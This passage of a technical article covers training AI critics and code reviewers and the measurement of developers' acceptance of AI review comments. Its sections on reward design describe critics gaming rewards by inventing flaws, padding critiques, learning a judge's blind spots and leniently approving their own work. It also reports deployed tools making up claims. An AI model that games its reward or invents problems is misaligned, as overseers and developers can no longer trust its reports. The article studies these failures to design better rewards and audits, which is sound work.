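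They suspect the ratings were the cause. Contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to check against, and a reward model trained on inconsistent ratings gives the critic a poor training signal. If that is right, losing the descriptions of known flaws hurt the critic more than having fewer faulty answers. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because removing the inserted bugs caused both.

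Training a critic mostly on faulty answers doesn't always make it report too many problems. Before the search step, CriticGPT was more conservative than ChatGPT, even though most of its training answers had bugs. The ratings also penalised spurious claims, which may have outweighed the lack of correct code in the training data.

### Ratings that favour thorough-looking critiques

CriticGPT's reward came from a model that predicted contractors' ratings. If contractors are impressed by a long list of problems and can't check them all, extra claims will raise the reward whether or not they are true.

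Contractors usually preferred model-written critiques to human ones (more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs), although the models nitpicked and invented problems far more often. This doesn't show that the contractors liked the spurious claims, because the models also caught more real bugs, and a contractor could reasonably put up with a nitpick to learn about a serious bug. But a reward model trained on such choices may learn to favour longer lists even when they include a few spurious claims.

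The evidence that length itself sways people comes mostly from ordinary chatbot answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews research showing that length confounds people's preferences, that reward models learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and that reinforcement learning can greatly amplify a slight bias in the data. Model judges may also favor longer critiques. *MM-CRITIC* (2025), a benchmark for critiques of answers about images, reports that its judge tended to score longer critiques higher, though longer critiques may also contain better reasoning.

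A reward that counts only the points a critique gets right encourages extra comments, because wrong ones aren't penalized. *Sphinx* (2026) trains code reviewers with a checklist of points a good review should cover. On a four-point checklist, a review with three comments that covers two points scores 50%, while a review with ten comments that covers three scores 75%, even if the other seven comments are wrong. Sphinx therefore multiplies the reward by a penalty that depends on the review's length relative to a reference review.

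A length penalty discourages padding, but it penalizes a true claim as much as a false one of the same length. It can also overcorrect. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, two methods of reducing the link between length and reward made the reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

Raters have difficulty judging a critique's claims, and giving them a known flaw to check against addresses this directly. CriticGPT's contractors had a known flaw for most of the training data, and the resulting critic made substantially fewer spurious claims than ChatGPT. Training on human ratings can therefore make a critic more precise, at least when the raters know what a good critique should find.

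### Full marks for an invented flaw

An automatic reward can avoid raters' tastes by checking only the critic's verdict, but then it ignores the reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into this problem while training a critic of proofs at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Experts had given each training proof a score *s* of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The critic had to summarise the problems it found and give its own score, *s*′. Its reward was:

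R<sub>score</sub> = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

(A separate term checked that the output had the right format.)

The reward can favour a critic that invents a flaw over one that finds the real flaw. If a proof has a fatal flaw, so that *s* = 0, a critic that invents a different fatal flaw and gives the proof 0 earns the full reward of 1. A critic that finds the real flaw but thinks it minor and gives the proof 0.5 earns only 0.5.

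Shao and colleagues' remedy is meta-verification, a second check of whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. Experts graded a sample of the critic's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. They then multiplied the critic's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, R<sub>meta</sub>:

R<sub>V</sub> = R<sub>format</sub> × R<sub>score</sub> × R<sub>meta</sub>

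For the proof with the fatal flaw, the rewards might be as follows, if the format is right and the meta-verifier judges correctly:

| Critic's analysis | *s*′ | R<sub>score</sub> | R<sub>meta</sub> | R<sub>V</sub> |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Finds the fatal flaw | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents a fatal flaw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds the real flaw but calls it minor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Finds nothing | 1 | 0 | any | 0 |

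Inventing a flaw now earns no more than missing the real one.

The score reward alone penalizes a critic for inventing a fatal flaw in a sound proof, because the critic's score of 0 doesn't match the experts' score of 1. The loophole therefore matters most when the training data contain few sound proofs. If 80% of the proofs had fatal flaws, a critic that scored every proof 0 and repeated a stock objection would average a score reward of 0.8.

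After training with the combined reward, the average quality of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for validation, and its scores were as accurate as before. The meta-verifier that supplied the reward also measured this rise, so some of it may come from the critic learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

Kong and colleagues provide a partial check, because they compared their critic's verdicts with experts' labels. Rewarding the explanation as well as the verdict made the critic accept slightly fewer invalid proofs and left false rejections almost unchanged. The difference was fewer than five proofs in a test of 94. The comparison also covered only verdicts, so it doesn't show how many invented flaws remained in the critiques.

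Meta-verification has spread to other critics. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies it to critics of images to discourage hallucinated reasons for rejecting an image, and *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) includes examples of it in the data used to train the Nemotron model for olympiad mathematics. But *SWE-Critix* (2026) still rewards a critic of coding agents' work only for the right final judgement. Over 91% of the critic's training data came with unit test results but no written reasoning, which helps to explain the choice. Tests can label a program as faulty with almost no effort, but they don't explain the fault.

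### Partial credit for a false reason

Kong and colleagues' meta-verifier compares each critique with an expert's notes on the proof, and its grades penalise false claims less severely than DeepSeek's can:

- A critique earns 1.0 if it reaches the right verdict, finds every relevant error and makes no material false claim.
- It earns 0.75 if it finds the first fatal error but misses lesser ones or adds a few secondary false claims.
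- It earns 0.5 if it correctly rejects the proof but misses the main error or relies on false claims.
- It earns nothing if its verdict is wrong.

A critic that rejects an invalid proof for an invented reason therefore still earns half the reward. This weakens the incentive to invent flaws compared with a verdict-only reward, but doesn't remove it.

The grades can also teach nitpicking. The meta-verifier is instructed to count a proof as correct only if the experts found no errors, including small ones such as a slip in notation, so a critic that accepts a proof with one harmless slip gets no credit. This may suit a strict grader, but a mathematician who wants to know whether the theorem holds would get complaints about notation.

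Because the meta-verifier must treat the expert's notes as the truth, it counts the critic's report of any real flaw the expert missed as a false claim. In training, this teaches the critic not to report real problems.

### Labelling new proofs automatically

Shao and colleagues used their critic to train a model that writes proofs. As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find, and the critic needed new labelled examples to keep up. Expert labelling was slow, so they automated it:

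1. The critic writes *n* independent analyses of a new proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, the system runs *m* meta-verifications. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. The system looks at the analyses that gave the proof its lowest score. If at least *k* of them are valid, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no analysis reported a problem that survived the check, the label is 1. In any other case, the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

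Suppose *n* = 16, *m* = 5 and *k* = 3, and five analyses score a proof 0 while the rest score it 1. If the meta-verifications confirm four of the five, the proof is labeled 0. If they confirm only one, the proof is sent to an expert or discarded. If they confirm none, the proof is labeled 1.

The procedure assumes that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. As with repeated passes of a critic, taking a majority vote removes many chance errors but not errors the models share.

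If all *n* analyses miss a flaw, the proof is wrongly labelled sound, and the next version of the critic learns to accept it. A persuasive false claim that appears in several analyses could get a sound proof labelled faulty. Shao and colleagues report that their automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, and these labels replaced all human annotation in the last two rounds of training.

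### Critics that review their own work

A model that criticises its own answers can have the opposite fault and miss real errors. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and judge each of its steps. After learning from examples alone, the model marked 4% of its answers as wrong, when 27% were wrong. Adding a reward for accurate critiques raised the share of wrong steps it identified from 31.6% to 57.3%.

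Shao and colleagues saw the same leniency when they asked their proof-writing model to assess its own proofs. It tended to call them correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. They based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment, and again multiplied the second part by a meta-verification grade. A model whose proof has a fatal flaw earns 0.24 for explaining the flaw and nothing for calling the proof correct. Inventing a flaw also earns nothing for the self-assessment.

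### Rewards from the revised answer

Another way to judge a critique is by its effect. An "actor" model answers a question, the critic comments, the actor revises, and the critic earns a reward that depends on whether the revised answer is right. This needs no expert critiques, only questions with known answers. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tested three such rewards on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, using a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, as both actor and critic:

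| Reward | Wrong, then right | Right, then right | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Final correctness | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in correctness | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Correction | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rewards made the critic too conservative. The actor changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones, but it didn't correct many more wrong answers. The correction reward made the critic too aggressive, so the actor corrected more wrong answers but was still likely to change correct ones to wrong ones. Each reward made the critic better at identifying either right or wrong answers and worse at identifying the other kind.

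A simple illustrative calculation, not from Xi and colleagues' paper, suggests why. Suppose an answer is wrong with probability *p*. If the critic approves it, the actor leaves it alone. If the critic objects, the actor fixes a wrong answer with probability *q* and spoils a right one with the same probability.

With the final-correctness reward, the critic can expect:

- 1 − *p* if it approves
- *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) if it objects

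Objecting changes the expected reward by *q*(2*p* − 1), so it raises the reward only if *p* is above 1/2. The change-in-correctness reward gives the same threshold, because it subtracts the original answer's correctness, which the critique can't affect.

With the correction reward, the critic can expect:

- 0.2(1 − *p*) if it approves
- *pq* + 0.2(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) if it objects

The difference is now *q*(1.2*p* − 0.2), so objecting pays if *p* is above 1/6.

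In Xi and colleagues' main experiments, the same small model answered 66% of the GSM8K problems correctly without a critic, so 34% of its answers were wrong. This error rate lies between the two thresholds, so a critic that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would score highest by approving everything under the first two rewards and objecting to everything under the third.

The assumption that objections repair and spoil answers equally often won't hold everywhere. If an objection repairs a wrong answer with probability *a* and spoils a right one with probability *b*, the thresholds become *b*/(*a* + *b*) for final correctness and 0.2*b*/(*a* + 0.2*b*) for the correction reward. Agarwal and colleagues' results give rough estimates of *a* and *b* for images. Their untrained critic, with its original prompt, asked for edits to 698 faulty images, of which the editor repaired 226 (32%),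 and to 65 correct images, of which the editor spoiled 23 (35%). Those rates give a threshold of 52% for final correctness, close to 1/2.

None of these rewards discourages nitpicks. If a critic objects to a variable's name and the revised answer is still right, the critic gets the same reward as if it had approved the answer. A critique can also get credit for an improvement it didn't cause, because the actor may do better on a second attempt anyway. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about selecting critiques for training. Its method keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful.

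### Verdicts first, then advice

A threshold of 1/2 maximizes the number of correct final answers if an objection is as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. But the critic can't tell which answers are above the threshold, so Xi and colleagues train it in two stages. In the first, it earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer is right and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns the final-correctness reward plus 0.2 for a right verdict, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic.

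On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-3B answered 36.9% correctly without a critic. CTRL, the best of the earlier methods they tested, rewards only the revised answer. It reached 46.1% after revision, and its critic's verdicts were right 69.3% of the time. Two-stage training raised these figures to 48.6% and 82.8%. Leaving out parts of the method gave:

| Training | Final accuracy (MATH) | Verdict accuracy (MATH) |
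|---|---:|---:|
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |
| Without the first stage | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Without the second stage | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Second stage without the verdict reward and drift penalty | 47.3% | 77.7% |
| Second stage with the change-in-correctness reward | 48.2% | 82.6% |
| Second stage with the correction reward | 47.7% | 82.0% |

When used alone, the correction reward made the critic too aggressive. The last two rows show that it lowered the score in each column by less than one percentage point when it was used after the first stage, with the verdict reward still in place. Once a critic can recognise wrong answers, the exact reward for its advice seems to matter much less.

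The first stage reopens the loophole that Shao and colleagues closed, because it rewards a correct verdict whatever the reasons given for it. The second stage probably closes part of that loophole, because an invented flaw is less likely to lead the actor to the right answer. The method depends on questions with checkable answers and on an actor that follows the critic's advice. It improved verdicts far more than final answers.

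### Training the model that receives the criticism

A false alarm spoils an answer only if the actor acts on it. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, therefore train the model that receives criticism, and leave the critic alone. The model answers a multiple-choice science question, gets a comment that challenges the answer, supports it or neutrally asks for a check, then answers again. The reward depends on both answers:

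| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---:|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |

If a revision repairs and spoils answers equally often, as assumed earlier, these weights make revising worthwhile only when the first answer has more than a 59% chance of being wrong. Removing the small penalty for staying wrong would raise that threshold to 62%, and increasing the penalty to 0.4 would lower the threshold to 53%. Xu and colleagues found that raising the penalty from 0 to 0.1 increased useful corrections, but at 0.4 corrections fell sharply and the model abandoned more right answers.

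Averaged over three science benchmarks, the larger of their two models, Qwen3.5-9B, changed as follows:

| Training | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy after criticism |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 2.8% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.9% | 3.7% | 45.0% |
| Full four-case training | 8.1% | 1.7% | 53.0% |
| The same, plus a separate model that settles the final answer | 13.5% | 4.6% | 55.6% |

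(The first two columns are shares of all questions.)

Rewarding only the final answer increased helpful and harmful changes about equally, so the two increases nearly cancelled out. The four-case reward increased helpful changes and reduced harmful ones. The main result of 55.6% also depends on an extra model that reconsiders the candidate answers, and this model brought back more harmful changes than the training had removed.

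The comments in this training contain no specific claims, so the model learns not to give in to tone alone, but it doesn't learn to check a detailed false claim, such as the imaginary `..` attack on the file function.

Training a critic with a more stubborn actor could create a new problem. As the actor's chance *b* of spoiling a right answer approaches zero, so does the threshold *b*/(*a* + *b*), and a reward based on the revised answer stops penalizing false alarms. The critic could then raise false alarms freely, and a person who later read its critiques would still have to check them all.

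### Setting a price for each false claim

Developers who want a critic to make fewer false claims can penalize them during training. *ProCrit* (2026) applies such a penalty to the overall judgement of a critic that reviews attempts to detect sarcasm in posts with images and text. The critic loses reward if it gives a correct answer a low score. It earns a reward for its written feedback only if the revised answer verifiably improves, which is meant to stop it from learning to make generic or unnecessary comments. But feedback that changes nothing isn't penalized, so the critic can still nitpick without losing reward as long as its score is right.

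A reward could instead go through the critique claim by claim, adding 1 for each true claim and subtracting *c* for each false one. A claim with probability *p* of being true would then raise the expected reward if:

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

To make the critic report claims above a chosen threshold *t*, the builder would set the penalty *c* to *t*/(1 − *t*). The checking times used earlier to decide which claims to show give a penalty of about 0.27 for bugs worth 60 minutes, 1.5 for problems worth 15 minutes, and 15 for trivial problems worth 6 minutes. A single penalty for all claims would therefore make the critic report too few serious bugs or too many trivial problems.

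Such a reward needs a judge to check every claim, and the critic will learn the judge's weaknesses. Training removes the false claims the judge catches, so those that remain will tend to be ones it accepts, and they may convince people too. Someone should regularly read a sample of the accepted claims during training, because the reward won't reveal this problem.

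## Developer acceptance of deployed AI code review

Once a critic reviews everyday work, nobody labels its claims as true or false, but companies and researchers often publish the share of its comments that developers accept. For code review, these rates range from under 1% to 74%. Much of the range comes from different definitions of acceptance, and none of the rates measures precision.

These tools review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. They comment on particular lines, and each comment starts a thread where people can reply.

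### What each signal records

| Signal | Why it can overstate precision | Why it can understate precision |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reaction | People may like a plausible false comment | Most people don't react at all |
| Reply | An author may write "fixed" without fixing anything | Many people act on a comment without replying |
| Resolved thread | People also close threads to dismiss a comment | People may fix the problem and leave the thread open |
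| Changed line | Someone may have believed a false claim, or edited the line for another reason | The fix may be in another file |
| Repaired defect | The repair may have had nothing to do with the comment | People postpone some real problems or decide to live with them |

None of these signals registers a flaw that the critic missed, so acceptance can stay high while recall falls.

Developers' reactions to review comments are hard to interpret because few developers leave them. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) describes AutoCommenter, a Google tool that checks code against the company's best practices. Only about 10% of its comments in code review received explicit feedback, such as a thumbs up, although later code changes resolved an estimated 40%. If a critic gets reactions to 10% of its comments, 80% of them positive, and every reaction is right,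 its precision could still be anywhere from 8% to 98%, depending on how many of the unrated comments are correct.

Developers also rarely reply to AI review comments. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. When an AI tool started the conversation, nobody followed up in 85% to 87% of cases. Replies can be misleading. Of 383 AI suggestions that developers had answered but not adopted, 11.2% had a reply saying the problem was fixed, but the researchers found no matching change.

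A developer may even resolve a thread to reject the comment. Since August, people resolving a comment from GitHub's reviewer, Copilot, have been able to choose "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect" as the reason (GitHub, 2026). All three close the thread, so counting resolved threads as accepted comments without checking the reason includes rejected ones.

When a developer changes code in response to an AI comment, the comment may have misled them. In interviews for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), one developer described AI comments that look reasonable but make no sense, and said that people change the code to follow them and introduce problems.

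### Code changes after OpenAI's comments

Trębacz and colleagues reported in December 2025 that authors at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the Codex reviewer's comments. More than 80% of reactions to its comments were positive, but the post doesn't give the share of comments that received a reaction.

Precision could be higher or lower than 52.7%. Some of the other comments were probably right but too minor to act on, and developers may have made some of the changes in response to false claims.

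Trębacz and colleagues also checked whether the model was overlooking its own mistakes, since the same underlying model writes and reviews code. Authors changed the code after 46% of comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% of comments on human ones. The researchers concluded that the reviewer was similarly effective on both, while acknowledging that the two sets of pull requests differ.

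The comparison is weak evidence on that question because it covers only the comments the reviewer made. If the reviewer missed half of Codex's bugs and described the rest accurately, the acceptance rate wouldn't change. The researchers' test on known issues is more informative, and the reviewer consistently found a larger share of the issues in human-written code. The gap of seven percentage points in acceptance rates is also ambiguous, because the comments on Codex's code may have been less accurate, or people may have taken less care over code they hadn't written.

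### Resolved threads on GitHub

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, July 2026) reports the highest rates for open-source projects. It analyzes 54,713 AI comments in 341 Python projects and counts a comment as resolved if its thread was marked resolved on GitHub.

| Tool | Comments | Resolved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% |

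The paper's counts imply that AI agents, rather than people, closed 1,627 of the 39,061 resolved threads. That share may grow because Copilot can now resolve comments automatically.

The ranking doesn't show that Copilot is the most accurate of the three, because the tools differ in what they comment on. Functional defects (missing or wrongly implemented features) made up 18% of Copilot's resolved comments but about 88% of Cursor's and Codex's. Copilot commented much more on documentation and alternative ways to write the code, which developers may find easier to accept. This probably explains only part of the gap between Copilot and Codex, since the two broad kinds of comment differ by about 7 percentage points in the paper's counts.

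Cynthia and colleagues give inconsistent dates. They kept projects with at least one pull request after December 2024, when the newest tool they considered came out, but say they analysed only pull requests created up to December 2023. They describe this cutoff as leaving a one-year buffer before they collected the data in early 2026. The 2023 date is probably a mistake, but the paper doesn't make the right one clear, so the rates can't be tied to particular versions of the tools.

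### Why comments stayed unresolved

Of the 15,652 unresolved comments, only 1,056 (6.7%) had any reply. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of the discussions in which the pull request's author had replied, and sorted them by what the replies showed:

| What the discussion showed | Discussions |
|---|---:|
| The developer accepted the advice but left the thread open | 114 |
| The existing code was intentional | 112 |
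| The comment was factually wrong or a false positive | 63 |
| The developer disagreed with the comment or questioned it | 39 |
| The matter needed more discussion | 36 |
| The developer passed the work to a colleague or an AI agent | 31 |
| The developer postponed the change | 25 |
| The developer accepted the drawback as a trade-off | 19 |
| The code already dealt with the problem | 12 |
| The developer dismissed the comment as having little value | 11 |
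| The tool had made something up | 4 |
| Other | 4 |

About a quarter of these "unresolved" comments had therefore succeeded. Only 67 discussions (14%) involved a wrong or fabricated claim. In one fabrication, the tool warned that a change had removed required Java setup steps that had never existed.

The 112 cases of intentional code were often false alarms of another sort. In one, the tool objected that an alert stayed on the screen, and the developer answered that it was only meant to be gone the next time the page loaded. The tool had described the behaviour correctly but didn't know what the developers wanted. (The paper's summary suggests that experienced developers rejected over 72% of comments for this reason. Its own counts show something else: experienced developers wrote the replies in 81 of the 112 cases, or 72%.)

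Wrong advice was more common among the 383 unadopted suggestions that Zhong and colleagues examined. Of these, 28.7% were incorrect or would have broken the code, and for another 24.0% the developer fixed the problem differently. All 383 suggestions included replacement code, which can be wrong even when the tool has found a real flaw.

Neither sample covers the majority who didn't reply. People may be more likely to reply when they disagree than when they make the change or never read the comment, so these shares can't be applied to all unaccepted comments.

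### Why other studies find much lower rates

In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) studied review tools that projects run through GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. For the four tools with enough data, between 0.9% and 19.2% of comments led to a relevant change in the merged code, compared with 60.0% of human comments in the same projects. Zhong and colleagues found that developers adopted 16.6% of AI code suggestions and 56.5% of human ones.

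Cynthia and colleagues also cite a paper by Goldman and colleagues as finding that 60–70% of model-written comments stay unresolved. But Zhong and colleagues describe the same paper as a study of human-written comments, so the figure needs checking against the original.

Company reports also vary. Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024) found in *Automated Code Review In Practice* that developers at the appliance maker Beko labelled 73.8% of a GPT-4 reviewer's comments as resolved. Sun, Xu and colleagues tracked how often someone at ByteDance later modified code that the AI reviewer BitsAI-CR had flagged. This rate peaked at 26.7%, compared with 35–46% for code flagged by human reviewers.

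| Source | Reviewer | AI comments accepted | Human comments accepted | What counts as acceptance |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Cihan and colleagues | Bot at Beko | 73.8% | – | The developer labels the suggestion as implemented |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Copilot, Cursor, Codex | 54.8–72.9% | – | A person or AI agent closes the thread |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Codex at OpenAI | 52.7% | – | The author changes the code in response |
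| *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* | AutoCommenter at Google | about 40% | – | Later changes appear to resolve the comment |
| Sun, Xu and colleagues | BitsAI-CR at ByteDance | 26.7% at its peak | 35–46% | Someone later modifies the flagged code |
| Zhong and colleagues | 16 AI tools | 16.6% | 56.5% | The merged code is closer to the suggestion than to the original |
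| Sun, Kuang and colleagues | Four GitHub Actions | 0.9–19.2% | 60.0% | The merged code deals with at least one specific point |

Acceptance rates depend heavily on how acceptance is defined. Zhong and colleagues also measured how often any related change followed an AI comment and survived into the merged code. The rate was 31.2% across the AI tools, and the rates for Copilot and Cursor didn't differ significantly from it. Cynthia and colleagues found that around 70% of Copilot and Cursor threads were resolved. The two studies covered different projects, but the gap of about 40 percentage points suggests that many resolved threads didn't lead to a lasting change.

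The tools differ too. Those in the GitHub Actions study ran on older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the least successful posted one comment about all the changes in a file, so developers had to work out which lines it meant. In the most widely used tool, ChatGPT-CodeReview, 40.4% of comments contained no specific suggestion. Excluding those comments would raise its rate only from 4.2% to about 7%, so vagueness explains only part of the low rate.

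Workplace rules also affect acceptance rates. Beko required developers to label every comment, with separate labels for faulty suggestions and those they chose not to implement. Its definition of acceptance is therefore stricter than GitHub's, although it relies on developers' own reports. In an open-source project, people can ignore a bot, and nobody changed the file again before the merge after 84% of ChatGPT-CodeReview's comments.

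Even a high acceptance rate doesn't show that the tool is worth using. At Beko, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the company introduced the bot, though the trend varied between projects. Developers mostly reported a minor improvement in code quality, and some complained about unnecessary corrections.

Teams can make a rate easier to interpret by measuring human comments the same way. BitsAI-CR's rate peaked at 58% to 76% of the human rate, while the rate for AI suggestions in Zhong and colleagues' data was 29% of the human rate.

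### Why a resolved thread may not mean a repair

Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, argues that a resolution is a claim about one version of the code and needs evidence from that version. In the paper's example, a reviewer notices that `parse_quantity('-3')` returns −3, although the function should reject every quantity that isn't positive. The code then goes through four revisions:

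1. Someone reformats the commented line. The platform now treats the comment as outdated, but the bug remains.
2. A new check rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero.
3. The author moves the check to a helper function and corrects it, which fixes the whole problem.
4. Someone edits the helper, and the function accepts zero again.

The code is correct only after the third revision. A tool that tracks changes to the commented line would report a fix after the first revision, and a test of the reviewer's example would pass after the second. Neither check would detect the fourth revision.

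Alenezi tested several ways of judging whether a reviewer's concern had been fixed, using 441 concerns in small Python programs. The simplest method counted a concern as permanently fixed once the commented lines had changed. Of the versions that still had the flaw, it counted 72.9% as fixed. (The match with Copilot's resolution rate is a coincidence.) Rerunning only the reviewer's example after each relevant change lowered this error rate to 37%, and running three tests lowered it to 11%.

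The revision histories were synthetic, and Alenezi wrote the partial fixes so that they would pass the reviewer's example. The experiment shows how these methods fail, but not how often a bug remains after its GitHub thread is resolved. Measuring that would require people to check real threads against the code. In the meantime, a team can keep a test with each serious comment, covering the reviewer's example and a few neighbouring cases, and rerun it when related code changes.

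### What developers find difficult

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and analysed 2,590 survey responses from July and August 2026. Respondents reported how often they met various problems with AI review:

| Problem | At least half the time |
|---|---:|
| AI comments missed important issues | 54% |
| Comments were too long or complex | 53% |
| Respondents worried that relying on AI had made their own review insufficient | 46% |
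| Authors didn't engage with AI comments | 45% |
| Comments were nitpicks | 42% |
| There were too many comments | 39% |
| Comments were inaccurate | 35% |
| Comments were hard or slow to verify | 28% |

These are participants' impressions, and only 9% of those invited took part. Still, their most common complaint was missed issues, which acceptance rates cannot measure.

More than half of developers had adapted by giving the AI instructions specific to their team or project, and as many had used several passes or several agents. Among those responding to comments that AI had posted, 56% had dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones. A smaller group, 11%, had scaled back AI review after complaints. One developer had let a bot post on its own until colleagues objected that it was too wordy, and now runs it privately and sifts through the results.

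Such habits change what acceptance rates measure. If people delete bad comments before posting the rest, developers will accept a larger share of the posted comments than they would of the critic's full output. Running the critic before opening a pull request can lower the acceptance rate, because the author fixes the obvious problems early and the comments that appear later may be more doubtful. Newman and colleagues' respondents rated a review before submission the most helpful of their strategies, so this effect could be common.

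How noisy a review bot was in the past also affects how developers respond to it now. One interviewee said the first versions of a review bot were so noisy that people would ignore it. A low acceptance rate may therefore partly reflect an earlier version's mistakes, as one would expect from research on alarm fatigue.

Most survey respondents said AI had improved the quality (78%) and speed (68%) of their reviews. But people who used AI for review didn't report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. Newman and colleagues suggest that heavy workloads may lead people to adopt AI review, which would hide some of its benefit.

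### How aiming for acceptance favours trivial comments

A team that tunes a critic to raise its acceptance rate may teach it to report easy problems. Suppose a critic makes 80 comments about naming, of which developers accept 90%, and 20 reports of possible bugs, of which they accept half. Its overall rate is 82%. If it stops reporting bugs, the rate rises to 90%, and developers lose ten useful bug reports.

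The critic would also waste developers' time. This estimate uses the checking times given earlier for the expected-value rule, counts accepted comments as correct, and assumes that a naming fix saves 6 minutes and a bug fix saves 60. The 20 bug reports would then save 400 minutes after subtracting checking time, but the 80 naming comments would take 48 minutes more to check than they save.

This pattern is milder in real data. Cynthia and colleagues counted a comment as useful if a person resolved it or said they had acted on it. About 74% of comments on documentation, naming, structure and similar matters were useful, compared with 67% of those on functional problems. The rate was highest (83.7%) for a small group of comments that gave no explanation, 89% of which concerned surface matters such as documentation, layout and names. Zhong and colleagues, however, found almost the same adoption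 rate for AI suggestions about defects (16.7%) and code improvements (16.8%).

Making a comment easier to accept can also raise the acceptance rate without making the comment more accurate. In Cynthia and colleagues' data, 75.5% of comments with a ready-made code change were useful by their measure, compared with 64.6% of the others. The comment features they measured, including length and clarity, predicted usefulness only slightly better than chance, so a team has little reason to expect that better wording would raise the rate much.

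ByteDance's results show that precision can improve without acceptance rising. During BitsAI-CR's first ten weeks, its precision improved, but the rate at which developers modified flagged code stayed around 15%. That rate later rose as the team removed underperforming rules. Some of the increase was automatic, because the team had picked rules for removal partly for their low modification rates.

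### A monitoring routine

Acceptance data are most useful for choosing which comments to check by hand. A team can divide each month's comments into those that people acted on, those they rejected and those they ignored, then read a random sample from each group. The reader should judge whether the claim was true and worth raising when the critic made it, without seeing how the developer responded. If group *i* contains a share *w*<sub>i</sub> of all comments and a share *s*<sub>i</sub> of its sample is right, then:

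estimated precision = Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>*s*<sub>i</sub>

For example, with 50 comments checked in each group:

| Response | Share of comments | Right in the sample | Contribution to precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Acted on | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Ignored | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| Rejected | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Total | 100% | – | 75% |

The estimate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Precision is well above the 60% acceptance rate because many ignored comments were right. The audit also found that one in ten of the comments people acted on was false or trivial, which acceptance data alone would not show. For serious flaws, the reader should also check that the final code contains a working repair.

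Tracking recall requires known flaws. Each month, and after every change of model or prompt, the team can run the critic on copies of recent changes with flaws inserted, and on old changes that later needed a bug fix. With 100 flaws and a recall of 60%, the standard error is about 5 points, so a difference of less than 14 points between two separate sets of this size could easily be chance. Running both versions of the critic on the same flaws makes smaller differences detectable. The team should also record bugs that reach users after the critic has passed the code.

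The reasons for rejection suggest what to change:

| Common reason | Response |
|---|---|
| The code was intentional | Add the design decision or convention to the critic's instructions |
| Other code already handled the problem | Let the critic read that code before commenting |
| The claim was false | Look for a repeated mistake and add a check or filter for it |
| The problem was real but postponed | Count the claim as correct and record it for later |
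| The comment was too minor | Stop showing that category |

A team should switch off comment categories that developers keep dismissing, as ByteDance did with its rules and Google does with checks that exceed Tricorder's 10% limit, unless those categories could reveal a catastrophic flaw. Before switching a category off, someone should read a sample of its dismissed comments, since some may be correct. The dismissal rate is also uncertain when counts are small. If developers dismiss 15 of 30 comments in a category, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

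The critic can keep generating comments in a disabled category without showing them to developers. The team can then check a few after each model update and restore the category if its comments have become accurate enough.
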